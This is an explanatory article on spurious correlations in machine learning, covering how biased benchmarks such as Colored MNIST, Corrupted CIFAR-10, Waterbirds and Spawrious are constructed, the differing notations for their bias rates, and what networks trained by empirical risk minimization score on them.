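# Spurious correlations in training data: how biased benchmarks are built and what they test

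## What a spurious correlation is and how a benchmark exposes it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but that the model should not rely on. The standard example is a program that sorts photographs into cows and camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand in green pasture and most camels stand on sand, so a program that checks only whether the ground is green will get nearly all of them right, but it will call a cow on a beach a camel. A biased benchmark reproduces this situation on purpose. Its builders put a misleading pattern into the training data at a rate they choose, then test the model on data in which they have removed or reversed the pattern.

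The cow example has some basis in fact, since Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) report in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that neural networks misclassify cows in unexpected places such as beaches. Later authors usually credit the example to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a paper on recognizing animals in pictures from twenty fixed camera traps. However, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the cow-and-camel classifier in *Invariant Risk Minimization* as a thought experiment, so it has no measured accuracy.

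### How a classifier comes to depend on the background

A classifier takes an input, here an image, and returns one answer from a fixed list. People train it on examples, each paired with the correct answer, called a label. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A feature is any property of the input that the answer could depend on, such as the outline of the animal or the color of the ground.

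Most training follows a principle called empirical risk minimization (ERM), which Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, treated as one of two basic ways to estimate a function from data. Among all possible settings of the parameters θ, ERM selects the one with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means the average is over the available data.

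This formula doesn't take into account the reason for an answer, so two classifiers that make the same errors receive the same score, even if one uses the animal and the other uses the grass. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that background color is a very easy signal to use and that relying on it barely raises the loss.

### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

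Models are usually tested on a random part of the data held back from training. This test set is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data, so the patterns in the training data also appear there. If nine in ten training cows stand on grass, about nine in ten test cows do too, and a model that relies on grass to recognize cows still scores well.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, always placing the stars at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to random guessing. At least three rules fit the original images: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons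 were smaller. No quantity of further images from the same source could have told these rules apart. (The result also depended on the type of network. The authors note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned the location rule.)

Random splitting can also remove evidence of which patterns vary between sources of data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike but hides which patterns change from writer to writer. Arjovsky and colleagues would rather keep the sources separate, and they call each one an environment. In their example, 80% of the cow pictures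 from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, and the difference is a sign that pasture is an unstable guide to whether a picture shows a cow.

Exposing the grass rule requires testing the model out-of-distribution, on data from a different distribution than the training data. The test has to change the relation between the background and the label, which many out-of-distribution tests don't do. Blurrier photographs of cows in pastures, for example, differ from the training data, but the grass rule still works on them.

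### One hundred colored digits

A small example helps define the remaining terms. Suppose a training set holds 50 handwritten threes and 50 sevens. The builder colors the threes red and the sevens green, but gives ten of the digits the wrong color.

| Group | Number of examples | Answer of a color-only rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red threes | 45 | "three", right | bias-aligned |
| Green threes | 5 | "seven", wrong | bias-conflicting |
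| Green sevens | 45 | "seven", right | bias-aligned |
| Red sevens | 5 | "three", wrong | bias-conflicting |

The builder wants the model to classify by shape, so shape is the intended feature and color is the spurious feature, or cue. The alignment rate, written ρ and sometimes called the bias degree, is the share of examples in which the cue matches the label, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. The terms in the last column come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting otherwise. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and cue, so two digits and two colors make four groups.

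In this example, a perfect shape rule makes no training errors and the color rule makes ten. But a large network can also reach zero errors by following color for the 90 aligned digits and memorizing the ten exceptions. ERM minimizes average training error, which is the same for both of these solutions, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, names such memorization as a reason very large models are especially prone to the problem.

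On 100 fresh digits from the same source, the network that memorized its exceptions would get about 90 right. The 10% error rate would look ordinary, and the score alone wouldn't reveal that color caused the errors. At an alignment rate of 99.5%, the network would get about 99.5% right, leaving hardly any errors to examine.

Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset more strictly. It must contain an attribute a that nearly determines the label y, so that almost no uncertainty about the label remains once the attribute is known. They write this as H(y | a) ≈ 0. The hundred digits above are only mildly biased by this standard, because knowing the color reduces the uncertainty about the label from one bit to about 0.47 bits. At 99.5% alignment, it would fall to about 0.05 bits.

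### In what sense the cue is "non-causal"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, and the link comes from chance or a third factor. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, starts from this definition. A common way to illustrate it is to imagine changing one variable and see whether the other would change too. A red three would still be a three if someone repainted it green, just as the cow would still be a cow on a beach.

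A benchmark needs a cue that does not determine the label, though the label may cause the cue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was meant to recognize collapsed lungs in medical images but instead relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The condition leads to the tube, but erasing the tube from the image would not change whether the lung is collapsed. Colored digits have the same structure because the builder chooses each digit's color based on its label.

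Causation alone does not settle which correlations a model may use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that the brightness of the night and the range of the tides both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model might predict tides from moonlight reasonably well. Of the 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations that they examined, only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more used definitions based on whether a correlation fails to carry over to new data (126) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Arjovsky and colleagues use a version of the new-data definition, in which a correlation is spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

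All of these definitions require someone to specify the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The background is the spurious feature if the model should identify the kind of bird, but if the model should identify the habitat from the same photographs, the background is the intended feature and the bird is spurious. Similarly, Nam and colleagues use one set of colored digits with either the digit or the color as the target. A benchmark's builder therefore has to declare the intended feature and cannot discover it by inspecting the data.

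The surveys disagree about how strong a spurious correlation can be. The formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* requires the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that this excludes some cases, because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The objection seems right for benchmarks. If all 100 digits had the matching color, there would be no conflicting examples, and the training data would contain no evidence about whether the builder meant shape or color. A definition ought to include this case, since it is the most severe form of the problem.

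### Why researchers plant the cue themselves

Spurious correlations cause real failures, including a well-documented one in detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from two hospital systems. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above one without) was 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the training hospitals than at the other (34.2% of images against 1.2%), and a separate network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so hospital-specific features could predict much of the diagnosis.

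It is much harder to say which features the pneumonia model used. Heatmaps showed that the network that identified hospitals responded to a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Some later accounts, including Bell and Wang's, mistakenly attribute this to the pneumonia model. Most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital, and Zech and colleagues state that they cannot fully assess what else contributed to the bias. Guesses about found data can also be wrong. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained on X-rays from a single region, which were expected to contain fewer spurious cues, did well internally and poorly elsewhere.

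When benchmark builders plant a cue, they know what it is, how often it matches the label, and which examples conflict with it. They can also change that rate while holding everything else fixed. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) used planted cues to test whether explanation methods, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a model, can reveal a spurious signal. Adding localized signals to the training images provided a correct explanation to compare with each method's output.

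The need for such benchmarks has grown with models that learn from web-scale data, where nobody can list the possible cues, let alone count them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 wrong answers that the model GPT-4o gave to questions about images, then used the model and human reviewers in turn to pick out 194 that a spurious cue might explain. For each one they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, and they kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue present. On the original images for these cases, all 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The low scores are partly a result of selection, since every case began as an error by GPT-4o, so the paired images are better evidence. But even the paired images leave the alignment rate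 unknown. In one case, an umbrella misleads a model into answering "rainy" on a sunny day, and no one can say how often umbrellas went with rain in that model's training data.

Other recent work on models that handle images and text also uses controlled images. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that accuracy on found photographs does not separate reliance on the background from confusion between similar classes. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers tested the model LLaVA-1.6-7B on scenes that lacked an object usually found in them. The model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of cases, though the researchers note that this does not establish where the model's associations came from.

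Planting a cue can make a benchmark unrealistic. Yang and colleagues call the usual benchmarks contrived and their tasks narrow, and nobody needs a classifier for red and green digits. Such a benchmark can show how a training method responds to a cue of known strength, but not whether the method would respond the same way on chest X-rays.

### What the builder chooses

One of the three things a benchmark builder decides is the training distribution, which includes which cue to plant, how often it matches the label, and how reliable the labels are. In published colored-digit benchmarks, the color matches the label from 80% of the time in Arjovsky and colleagues' version to 99.5% in the most extreme setting of Nam and colleagues.

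The result also depends on the test distribution. The color-only rule from the table scores 90% on digits from the training distribution, 50% if color and digit are unrelated, and 10% if nine in ten digits have the wrong color. A perfect shape rule scores 100% in all three cases.

The last decision is how to score the model, and it can matter as much as the test data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM averaged 97.3% accuracy on in-distribution test data, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird type and background, was 60.0%.

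## Building the training set: the cue, the coupling and the rate

To build a biased training set, a researcher picks a cue, decides which value of the cue goes with which label (the coupling), and sets how often the two go together (the rate). Colored digits are the easiest case, because recoloring an image doesn't change the shape in it. MNIST has 60,000 grayscale training images of the digits 0 to 9, so color carries no information until the researcher adds color to the images.

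### A recipe for ten colored digits

The steps below follow the version by Nam and colleagues, with some bookkeeping added at the end.

1. Choose ten distinct colors and assign one to each digit, so that no two digits share a color.
2. Choose the alignment rate ρ, for example 0.95.
3. For each digit, pick a share ρ of its images at random and give them the digit's own color.
4. Give each remaining image one of the other nine colors, with an equal chance for each.
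5. Record the color of every image next to its label.
6. Count the images whose color matches their digit, and publish the count along with the rate.

As a formula, the probability that an image of digit y receives color c is

p(c | y) = ρ if c is the color assigned to y, and (1 − ρ)/9 otherwise.

At ρ = 0.95, this gives 57,000 bias-aligned images and 3,000 bias-conflicting ones. There are 90 ways to combine a digit with a wrong color, so each combination gets about 33 images. At ρ = 0.995, only 300 conflicting images remain, or about three per combination.

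If the ten digits are about equally common, assigning each digit its own color and spreading the exceptions evenly keeps each color on about a tenth of the images at every rate. Changing ρ then changes only how often each color goes with each digit. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) likewise assumes that each value of the cue is as common in the test data as in the training data. This separates a model's reliance on the cue from the problem of handling unfamiliar colors.

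Bahng and colleagues built their own version, Biased MNIST, which colors the background instead of the digit. They also used higher rates of 0.99, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999. At 0.999, a set of 60,000 images has about 60 conflicting examples to cover 90 wrong combinations of digit and color, so at least 30 combinations never occur.

Their recipe draws the color of each image independently, with probability ρ for the matching one, so the number of conflicting images varies from one build to the next. At ρ = 0.999, the standard deviation of that number is about 8, which is large for an average of 60. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *General Greedy De-bias Learning* by repeating their Biased MNIST experiments four times with different random seeds. Picking an exact share of the images, as in step 3, keeps the number fixed.

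Recording the colors lets researchers score each group separately. Some repair methods also need the recorded colors as input. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), for example, trains one network to predict the color from a second network's features, and trains the second to make that prediction fail.

### Converting between notations

Papers report the rate in several ways. Nam and colleagues give the percentage of aligned images (95, 98, 99 and 99.5), while Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, give the percentage of conflicting images (5, 2, 1 and 0.5) for the same four settings. The term "bias ratio" can mean either share, even in papers that use closely related data. It means the aligned share in *CosFairNet* (Dwivedi, Kumari and Kurmi, 2024) and the conflicting share in *Training Debiased Subnetworks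 with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

The two-class version of Colored MNIST by Arjovsky and colleagues uses a flip rate instead. Each label has a color, and the flip rate is the probability that an image gets the other label's color. The flip rates in the two training environments are 0.2 and 0.1, so the alignment rates are 0.8 and 0.9. These rates compare the color with the recorded label, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

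| Notation | Used by | Relation to ρ | Value when ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | Bahng and colleagues, Han and colleagues | ρ | 0.95 |
| Ratio of bias-aligned samples | Nam and colleagues | 100ρ | 95% |
| "Bias ratio" | Dwivedi and colleagues | 100ρ | 95% |
| Ratio of bias-conflicting samples | Lee and colleagues | 100(1 − ρ) | 5% |
| "Bias ratio" | Park and colleagues | 100(1 − ρ) | 5% |
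| Flip rate (two classes) | Arjovsky and colleagues | 1 − ρ | 0.05 |
| Share r with a color drawn from all K colors | any builder who recolors this way | r = (1 − ρ) × K/(K − 1) | 0.056 for ten classes, 0.10 for two |

A set is unbiased when ρ equals one divided by the number of classes, as *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) writes it. With ten colors, an image colored at random matches its digit one time in ten, so the unbiased rate is 0.1. With two classes, it is 0.5. A set with ρ = 0 is biased in either case, because no image ever has the color assigned to its class, so the color rules out one answer. Han and colleagues define 0.1 as the unbiased condition but at one point mistakenly call a test set with ρ = 0 unbiased.

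The same ρ can therefore stand for couplings of different strength. One way to compare them is to ask what share of the images the builder would have to match on purpose if the rest got random colors. That share is

s = (ρ − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which is 0 when color and label are unrelated and 1 when they always match. For the two-class rates of 0.8 and 0.9, s is 0.6 and 0.8. For ten classes at 0.95, s is 0.94. The gap between the two families of Colored MNIST is thus wider than the raw rates suggest.

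### When the stated rate differs from the actual one

The last row of the table is easy to get wrong. If a builder wants 5% conflicting images and gives 5% of the digits a color drawn from all ten, one in ten of those digits will receive its own digit's color by chance and be aligned. Only 4.5% of the set will conflict. Step 4 of the recipe prevents this by drawing from the other nine colors, and the description of Biased MNIST also specifies "any other colour" for the exceptions.

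A widely reused version of Colored MNIST seems to contain this error. Lee and colleagues list the exact number of aligned and conflicting images in each of their four 55,000-image training sets. In all four, the share of conflicting images is lower than stated.

| Stated conflicting share | Count at the stated share | Expected count if one in ten matches by chance | Actual count | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
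| 0.5% | 275 | 247.5 | 249 | 0.45% |
| 1% | 550 | 495 | 491 | 0.89% |
| 2% | 1,100 | 990 | 986 | 1.79% |
| 5% | 2,750 | 2,475 | 2,449 | 4.45% |

Ordinary sampling noise is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If each of the 55,000 images had an independent 5% chance of conflicting, the count would have a standard deviation of about 51, and 2,449 is almost six standard deviations below the expected 2,750. If the builders instead gave exactly 2,750 images a random color from all ten, the expected count would be 2,475 with a standard deviation of about 16, and 2,449 would be less than two standard deviations away. The other three counts fit this second explanation even better.

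The shortfall also doesn't appear in Lee and colleagues' version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of distorted photographs. Its conflicting shares are 0.51%, 0.98%, 1.97% and 4.98%, very close to the stated 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Still, chance matching is an inference from the counts. Lee and colleagues don't explain the numbers, and they say they color digits as Nam and colleagues do, whose written recipe excludes chance matches. Only the code that generated the images could confirm whether chance matching explains the shortfall.

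Park and colleagues repeat the same four pairs of counts under the same labels. Comparisons between methods trained on this set remain fair because every method uses the same images. Comparing a "5%" result on this set with a "95% aligned" result on another is a problem, because a set that follows the written recipe of Nam and colleagues has 3,000 conflicting images at that rate, while this one has 2,449, or 18% fewer.

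Results can depend on the number of distinct conflicting images as well as their share. Lee and colleagues trained networks on batches in which half the images were conflicting, drawing those images from either their 5% set or their 1% set. Images from the 1% set were repeated more often, but this did not make up for having fewer of them. Accuracy on an unbiased test set was 83.8% with the 5% set and 67.2% with the 1% set.

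Two sets called "Colored MNIST" can differ in more than the rate. Dwivedi and colleagues note that the construction varies considerably with the coloring protocol, so they reused an existing set and compared their method only with others tested on it. This seems the right policy for anyone comparing published numbers.

### Varying the spread of the colors

Kim and colleagues control the bias through the variance of each digit's color instead of a matching rate. They give each digit a mean color and draw the color of every training image of that digit from a normal distribution around the mean. They vary the variance σ² from 0.02 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005. A small variance keeps the ten colors apart, while a large one makes them overlap, so that a reddish digit might belong to either of two classes.

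Converting the variance into an alignment rate requires knowing the colors. If two digits have mean colors a distance d apart, a rule that assigns each image to the nearer mean errs with probability Φ(−d/2σ), where σ² is the variance and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When each color channel runs from 0 to 1 and d is 0.5, the rule errs on about 4% of images at the smallest variance and 13% at the largest. For pure red and pure green, which are much further apart, it errs on fewer than 0.1% at either variance. The same variance can therefore produce a strong bias or a weaker one, depending on which ten colors the builder picked.

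The exceptions also differ in kind. In the recipe with a matching rate, a conflicting seven has a color that clearly belongs to another digit. In the version by Kim and colleagues, color is sometimes unclear but rarely points clearly to the wrong digit. This affects which repair methods the set can test. Nam and colleagues propose a method that gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, and they state that it assumes conflicting examples exist. If a training set has almost none, the method has few conflicting examples to give extra weight to.

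Nam and colleagues also vary the spread, but separately from the rate, to change how easy the color is to learn. Their standard deviations run from 0.005 to 0.05. Kim and colleagues report variances instead, and their smallest, 0.02, is a standard deviation of 0.14. If the two papers measure color on the same scale, that is nearly three times the widest spread Nam and colleagues used. Within the narrow range that Nam and colleagues tried, the spread hardly affected ordinary training, and accuracy on the unbiased test set stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%.

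### Corrupted CIFAR-10: distortion as the cue

The same method works with other cues. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, including planes, cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training. To make Corrupted CIFAR-10, a builder assigns a type of image damage to each class, applies it to a share ρ of the images in that class, and applies one of the other nine types to the rest. The damage comes from a set of standard distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to test classifiers on poor images. In the version by Lee and colleagues, planes usually have altered brightness, birds have random noise, and cats have a layer of frost.

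At least three versions share the name, two of them made by Nam and colleagues. Their first uses weather effects and digital changes such as snow, fog, altered contrast and JPEG compression. Their second uses four kinds of noise and five kinds of blur. Its tenth "corruption" leaves the image unchanged, so one class usually appears in clean images. Lee and colleagues picked a different set of ten and applied each at the highest of five severity levels. All three versions use the same four nominal rates, so papers need to state the version as well as the rate when they report a result.

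Making a distortion cue more obvious also makes the object harder to see. Heavy blur, for example, is easier to recognize than light blur, but it hides more of the object. Recoloring a digit leaves its shape intact, so the builder can strengthen a color cue without this problem. Nam and colleagues vary the severity of the distortion to change the difficulty of the cue, and they acknowledge that images lose their distinguishing characteristics as the damage gets worse. A model may therefore do badly on severely corrupted images partly because the objects are hard to recognize. To separate this effect from the effect of the bias, Nam and colleagues trained a second model on an unbiased set with the same distortions. It reached about 80%, compared with 96% for a similar control on colored digits.

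### Compositing: Waterbirds

With photographs, builders usually can't change the cue by altering pixel colors. One alternative is compositing, or pasting an object from one picture into another, which Sagawa and colleagues used to make Waterbirds. They took the birds from CUB, a collection of photographs with masks marking the bird's pixels, and the scenes from Places, a collection of labeled locations. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

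Each bird is labelled by its species. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the waterbirds as seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other birds are landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024) match these percentages.

| | Land background | Water background | Share on the matching background |
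|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 95.0% |

Read by column, the table shows that 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds, but only 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds. The second figure is lower because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so the 5% of landbirds placed on water make up a noticeable share of the water scenes. The column percentages measure how well the background predicts the bird, which is the prediction a model has to make. Row and column percentages are the same in a set with equally common classes and evenly spread exceptions, like the colored digits. In an unbalanced set, a single rate is not enough, and the builder should publish the count for every group.

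A second version of Waterbirds has no exceptions in its training set, so the correlation is 100%. *AIM* (2025) uses both versions and describes this one as the most extreme challenge. Because the labels match the bird and the background equally well, a model that succeeds must rely on something other than the labels to favor the bird, such as earlier training on other pictures or an assumption built into the method.

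Compositing combines real photographs with exact control. The builder can put any bird on any background, so the rate doesn't depend on how often albatrosses appear in forests. However, the method needs a good mask for every object, and the pasted result can look artificial.

### Subsampling: selecting photographs by their labels

If a collection already records both the intended feature and the cue, a builder can create a bias by choosing which photographs to keep. Lee and colleagues built BFFHQ this way from FFHQ, a large collection of face photographs. The model has to classify each person as young (10 to 29) or old (40 to 59), and gender is the cue. The training set has 19,104 images of young women and old men, and 96 conflicting images (0.5% of the set) of old women and young men.

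Kim and colleagues had earlier selected photographs so strictly that no exceptions remained. They sorted pictures of dogs and cats by the brightness of the animal, leaving out ambiguous cases such as dalmatians, and made one training set of 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats and another of 6,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats. Having both sets is a useful check, because a result that appears in only one may depend on something particular to bright dogs or dark cats.

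Subsampling uses only unaltered photographs, but the builder depends on what the collection contains and how accurate its labels are. Kim and colleagues also made biased sets of celebrity faces by age and gender, and found the labels so noisy that they first checked them against the estimates of other networks. This cleaning left 112,340 of the 460,723 images. When almost all images are aligned, even rare labeling errors can outnumber the intended exceptions. If 1% of the aligned images in a set like BFFHQ had a wrong age or gender label, the set would contain about 190 unrecorded conflicting images, twice as many as the 96 recorded ones.

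Where no labels for the cue exist, people can sort the images by hand. Nam and colleagues did this for Biased Action Recognition, a set that pairs six actions with typical places, such as climbing with rock walls and pole vaulting with the sky. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged only whether the typical place was visible in each picture, so the cue is less precise than a color. The 1,941 pictures with the typical place went into the training set, which is therefore fully aligned by design, and the 654 pictures without it went into the evaluation set.

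CelebA often appears alongside these datasets, but its bias was already in the photographs. It contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 attributes. The usual task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, with gender as the cue. *Mind the GAP* lists 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair in the training data, and 22,880 women and 1,387 men with blond hair. These add up to 162,770, the size of the official training set, so nobody removed photographs to create the correlation.

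For a dataset like CelebA, the four group counts are much more informative than a single alignment rate ρ. The obvious coupling pairs women with blond hair and men with other hair, but a rule based on it would classify only 55% of the training images correctly, because most of the women aren't blond. Answering "not blond" every time would be right for 85%. Gender still helps predict hair color, since 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, but "not blond" remains the best guess for both. Accuracy suffers most on blond men, who make up 0.9% of the images.

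CelebA's advantage is that its correlation is real, and no benchmark builder chose its strength. This also means that nobody can raise or lower the rate without discarding data. A builder who wanted four groups of equal size could keep only 1,387 images from each, in total 3.4% of the training set.

### Generating images to order

Bahng and colleagues point out that removing a bias from real photographs requires either collecting rare examples or generating them, and that both are expensive. Models that generate images from text have since made the second option much cheaper. In 2023, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues introduced Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in settings such as deserts, jungles and snow. They could generate as many pictures of each combination of breed and background as they needed, without using masks or searching for rare photographs.

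Spawrious has two kinds of coupling. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show all four breeds against one shared background, which gives no information about the breed. The color of a miscolored digit, such as a red seven, instead suggests the wrong label. The one-to-one training images therefore include uninformative backgrounds but no misleading ones.

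The many-to-many version ties a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. Bulldogs might appear in the desert in the first environment and in the jungle in the second, with dachshunds the other way around, while the other two breeds share two other backgrounds. Within one environment, the background completely identifies the breed. When a learner pools the two environments, a desert background only narrows the breed to bulldog or dachshund, and the model has to look at the animal to decide between them. This version therefore tests a partial shortcut. An alignment rate can't describe this coupling, because no background belongs to a single breed.

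Generating images gives the builder more freedom than compositing or subsampling, but the results depend on the image model. The model may fail to draw the requested breed or setting, and it may add unplanned, unrecorded correlations, such as a typical pose for a breed.

Benchmarks for graphs (networks of nodes and links) use the same design. In Spurious-Motif, a small pattern in the graph determines which of three labels is correct. The larger structure around it matches the label at a rate b of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a rate of one third would mean no bias.

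## Binary Colored MNIST: how label noise makes color the better predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made a quarter of the training labels in two-class Colored MNIST wrong. A perfect shape rule therefore gets only 75% of the training images right, whereas in most of the training sets described so far, a model that used the intended feature perfectly would make almost no errors. A color rule gets 85% right, so minimizing average error favors color over shape.

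### The construction

Arjovsky and colleagues start from the grayscale digits and treat each image as follows.

1. Give the image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which counts as the correct answer in both training and testing.
3. Copy the final label and flip the copy with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test environment.
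4. Color the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

A seven, for example, starts with the label 1, and step 2 changes that label to 0 one time in four. In the second training environment, a seven whose label was changed has a 90% chance of being green, the color that goes with 0. Color therefore provides information about the flip that shape can't.

Color's advantage depends on the order of the steps. If the builder colored the digits by their preliminary labels, with the same flip rates, color would match the final label on only 65% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second. Color would then be a noisy copy of shape, and the best rule for the training data would ignore it.

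Papers describe the color rates in two ways. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use "correlation" for the alignment rates, which are 0.8 and 0.9 in the training environments. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, give the correlation coefficients, 0.6 and 0.8. A "correlation of 0.8" therefore refers to the first environment in Creager et al. and the second in Zhang et al.

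### The best rule for the training data

Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits, one for the half of the digits that the shape belongs to and one for the color. They write the label Y as +1 or −1, with equal probability, and define

X₁ (shape) = Y, with its sign flipped with probability α
X₂ (color) = Y, with its sign flipped with probability β

Here α is 0.25 in every environment, and β is 0.2, 0.1 or 0.9. The two flips are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of images in each of four cases. The training column below uses the average β of 0.15.

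| Which features match the final label | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Both shape and color | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Color only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Shape and color point to different labels in the two middle rows, which cover 32.5% of the training images. Within those rows, the odds that color is right are

(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 1.9.

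The best rule for the training data therefore follows color whenever color and shape disagree. This is equivalent to using color alone, so the rule scores 85% in training and 10% in the test environment.

The best rule uses shape only to set its confidence. If shape and color agree, the label they indicate is right 94% of the time, and if they disagree, color is right 65% of the time. Kamath and colleagues calculate that ERM with squared loss outputs 0.89 in the first case and 0.31 in color's direction in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. These outputs are the same two probabilities, rescaled. Accuracy depends only on the output's sign, which always follows color, so it doesn't reflect any use of shape.

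The ERM rule's misplaced confidence gives it a squared loss of 0.985 in the test environment, compared with 0.375 for the best shape rule. A model that always outputs 0, favoring neither label, has a loss of 0.5.

### What trained networks scored

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network with ERM ten times. Its accuracy averaged 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on grayscale images, and it scored 73.5% and 73.0%, respectively. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) is one of the papers that repeat both experiments.

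| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | How often it follows shape when shape and color disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal color rule | 85% | 10% | 0% |
| ERM, Ahuja and colleagues | 84.9% | 10.5% | 1% |
| ERM, Creager and colleagues | 86.3% | 13.8% | 6% |
| ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues | 87.4% | 17.1% | 11% |
| ERM, Zhang and colleagues | not listed | 27.3% | 27% |
| Grayscale, Ahuja and colleagues | 71.8% | 71.4% | – |
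| Grayscale, Arjovsky and colleagues | 73.5% | 73.0% | – |
| Ideal shape rule | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the two-bit model. Suppose a network follows shape on a share q of the images where shape and color disagree, and follows color on the rest of them. In the test environment, shape is right and color is wrong on 67.5% of all images, while color is right and shape is wrong on 2.5%. Test accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.65q, so a score of 17.1% implies that q is about 0.11.

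With a single value of q, this calculation almost exactly fits three results from a variant with 20% label noise. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) reports that ERM scored 88.4%, 55.0% and 21.7% when the color was wrong on 10%, 50% and 90% of test images. A network that followed shape on one sixth of the disagreements would score 88.3%, 55.0% and 21.7%.

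The training score is 87.4%, but no rule that uses only shape and color can be expected to exceed 85%, because the flips are random. The extra points must come from fitting individual training images, including some with wrong labels. A network with q = 0.11 would get about 84% on new images from the training environments.

Kamath and colleagues list several reasons why real networks depart from the ideal. The training set is finite, the network may be unable to classify digits perfectly, and the training algorithm may not find the best solution. The margin in favor of color is also fairly thin, at 65 to 35, so small errors could lead the network to classify some images by shape. Training settings can also affect the result. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for their ERM network arbitrarily, while Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by test score, which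 may explain why their ERM result is the highest. Ahuja and colleagues came within half a point of the ideal on a rebuilt version of the dataset, so the 17.1% probably reflects the network's training more than the data.

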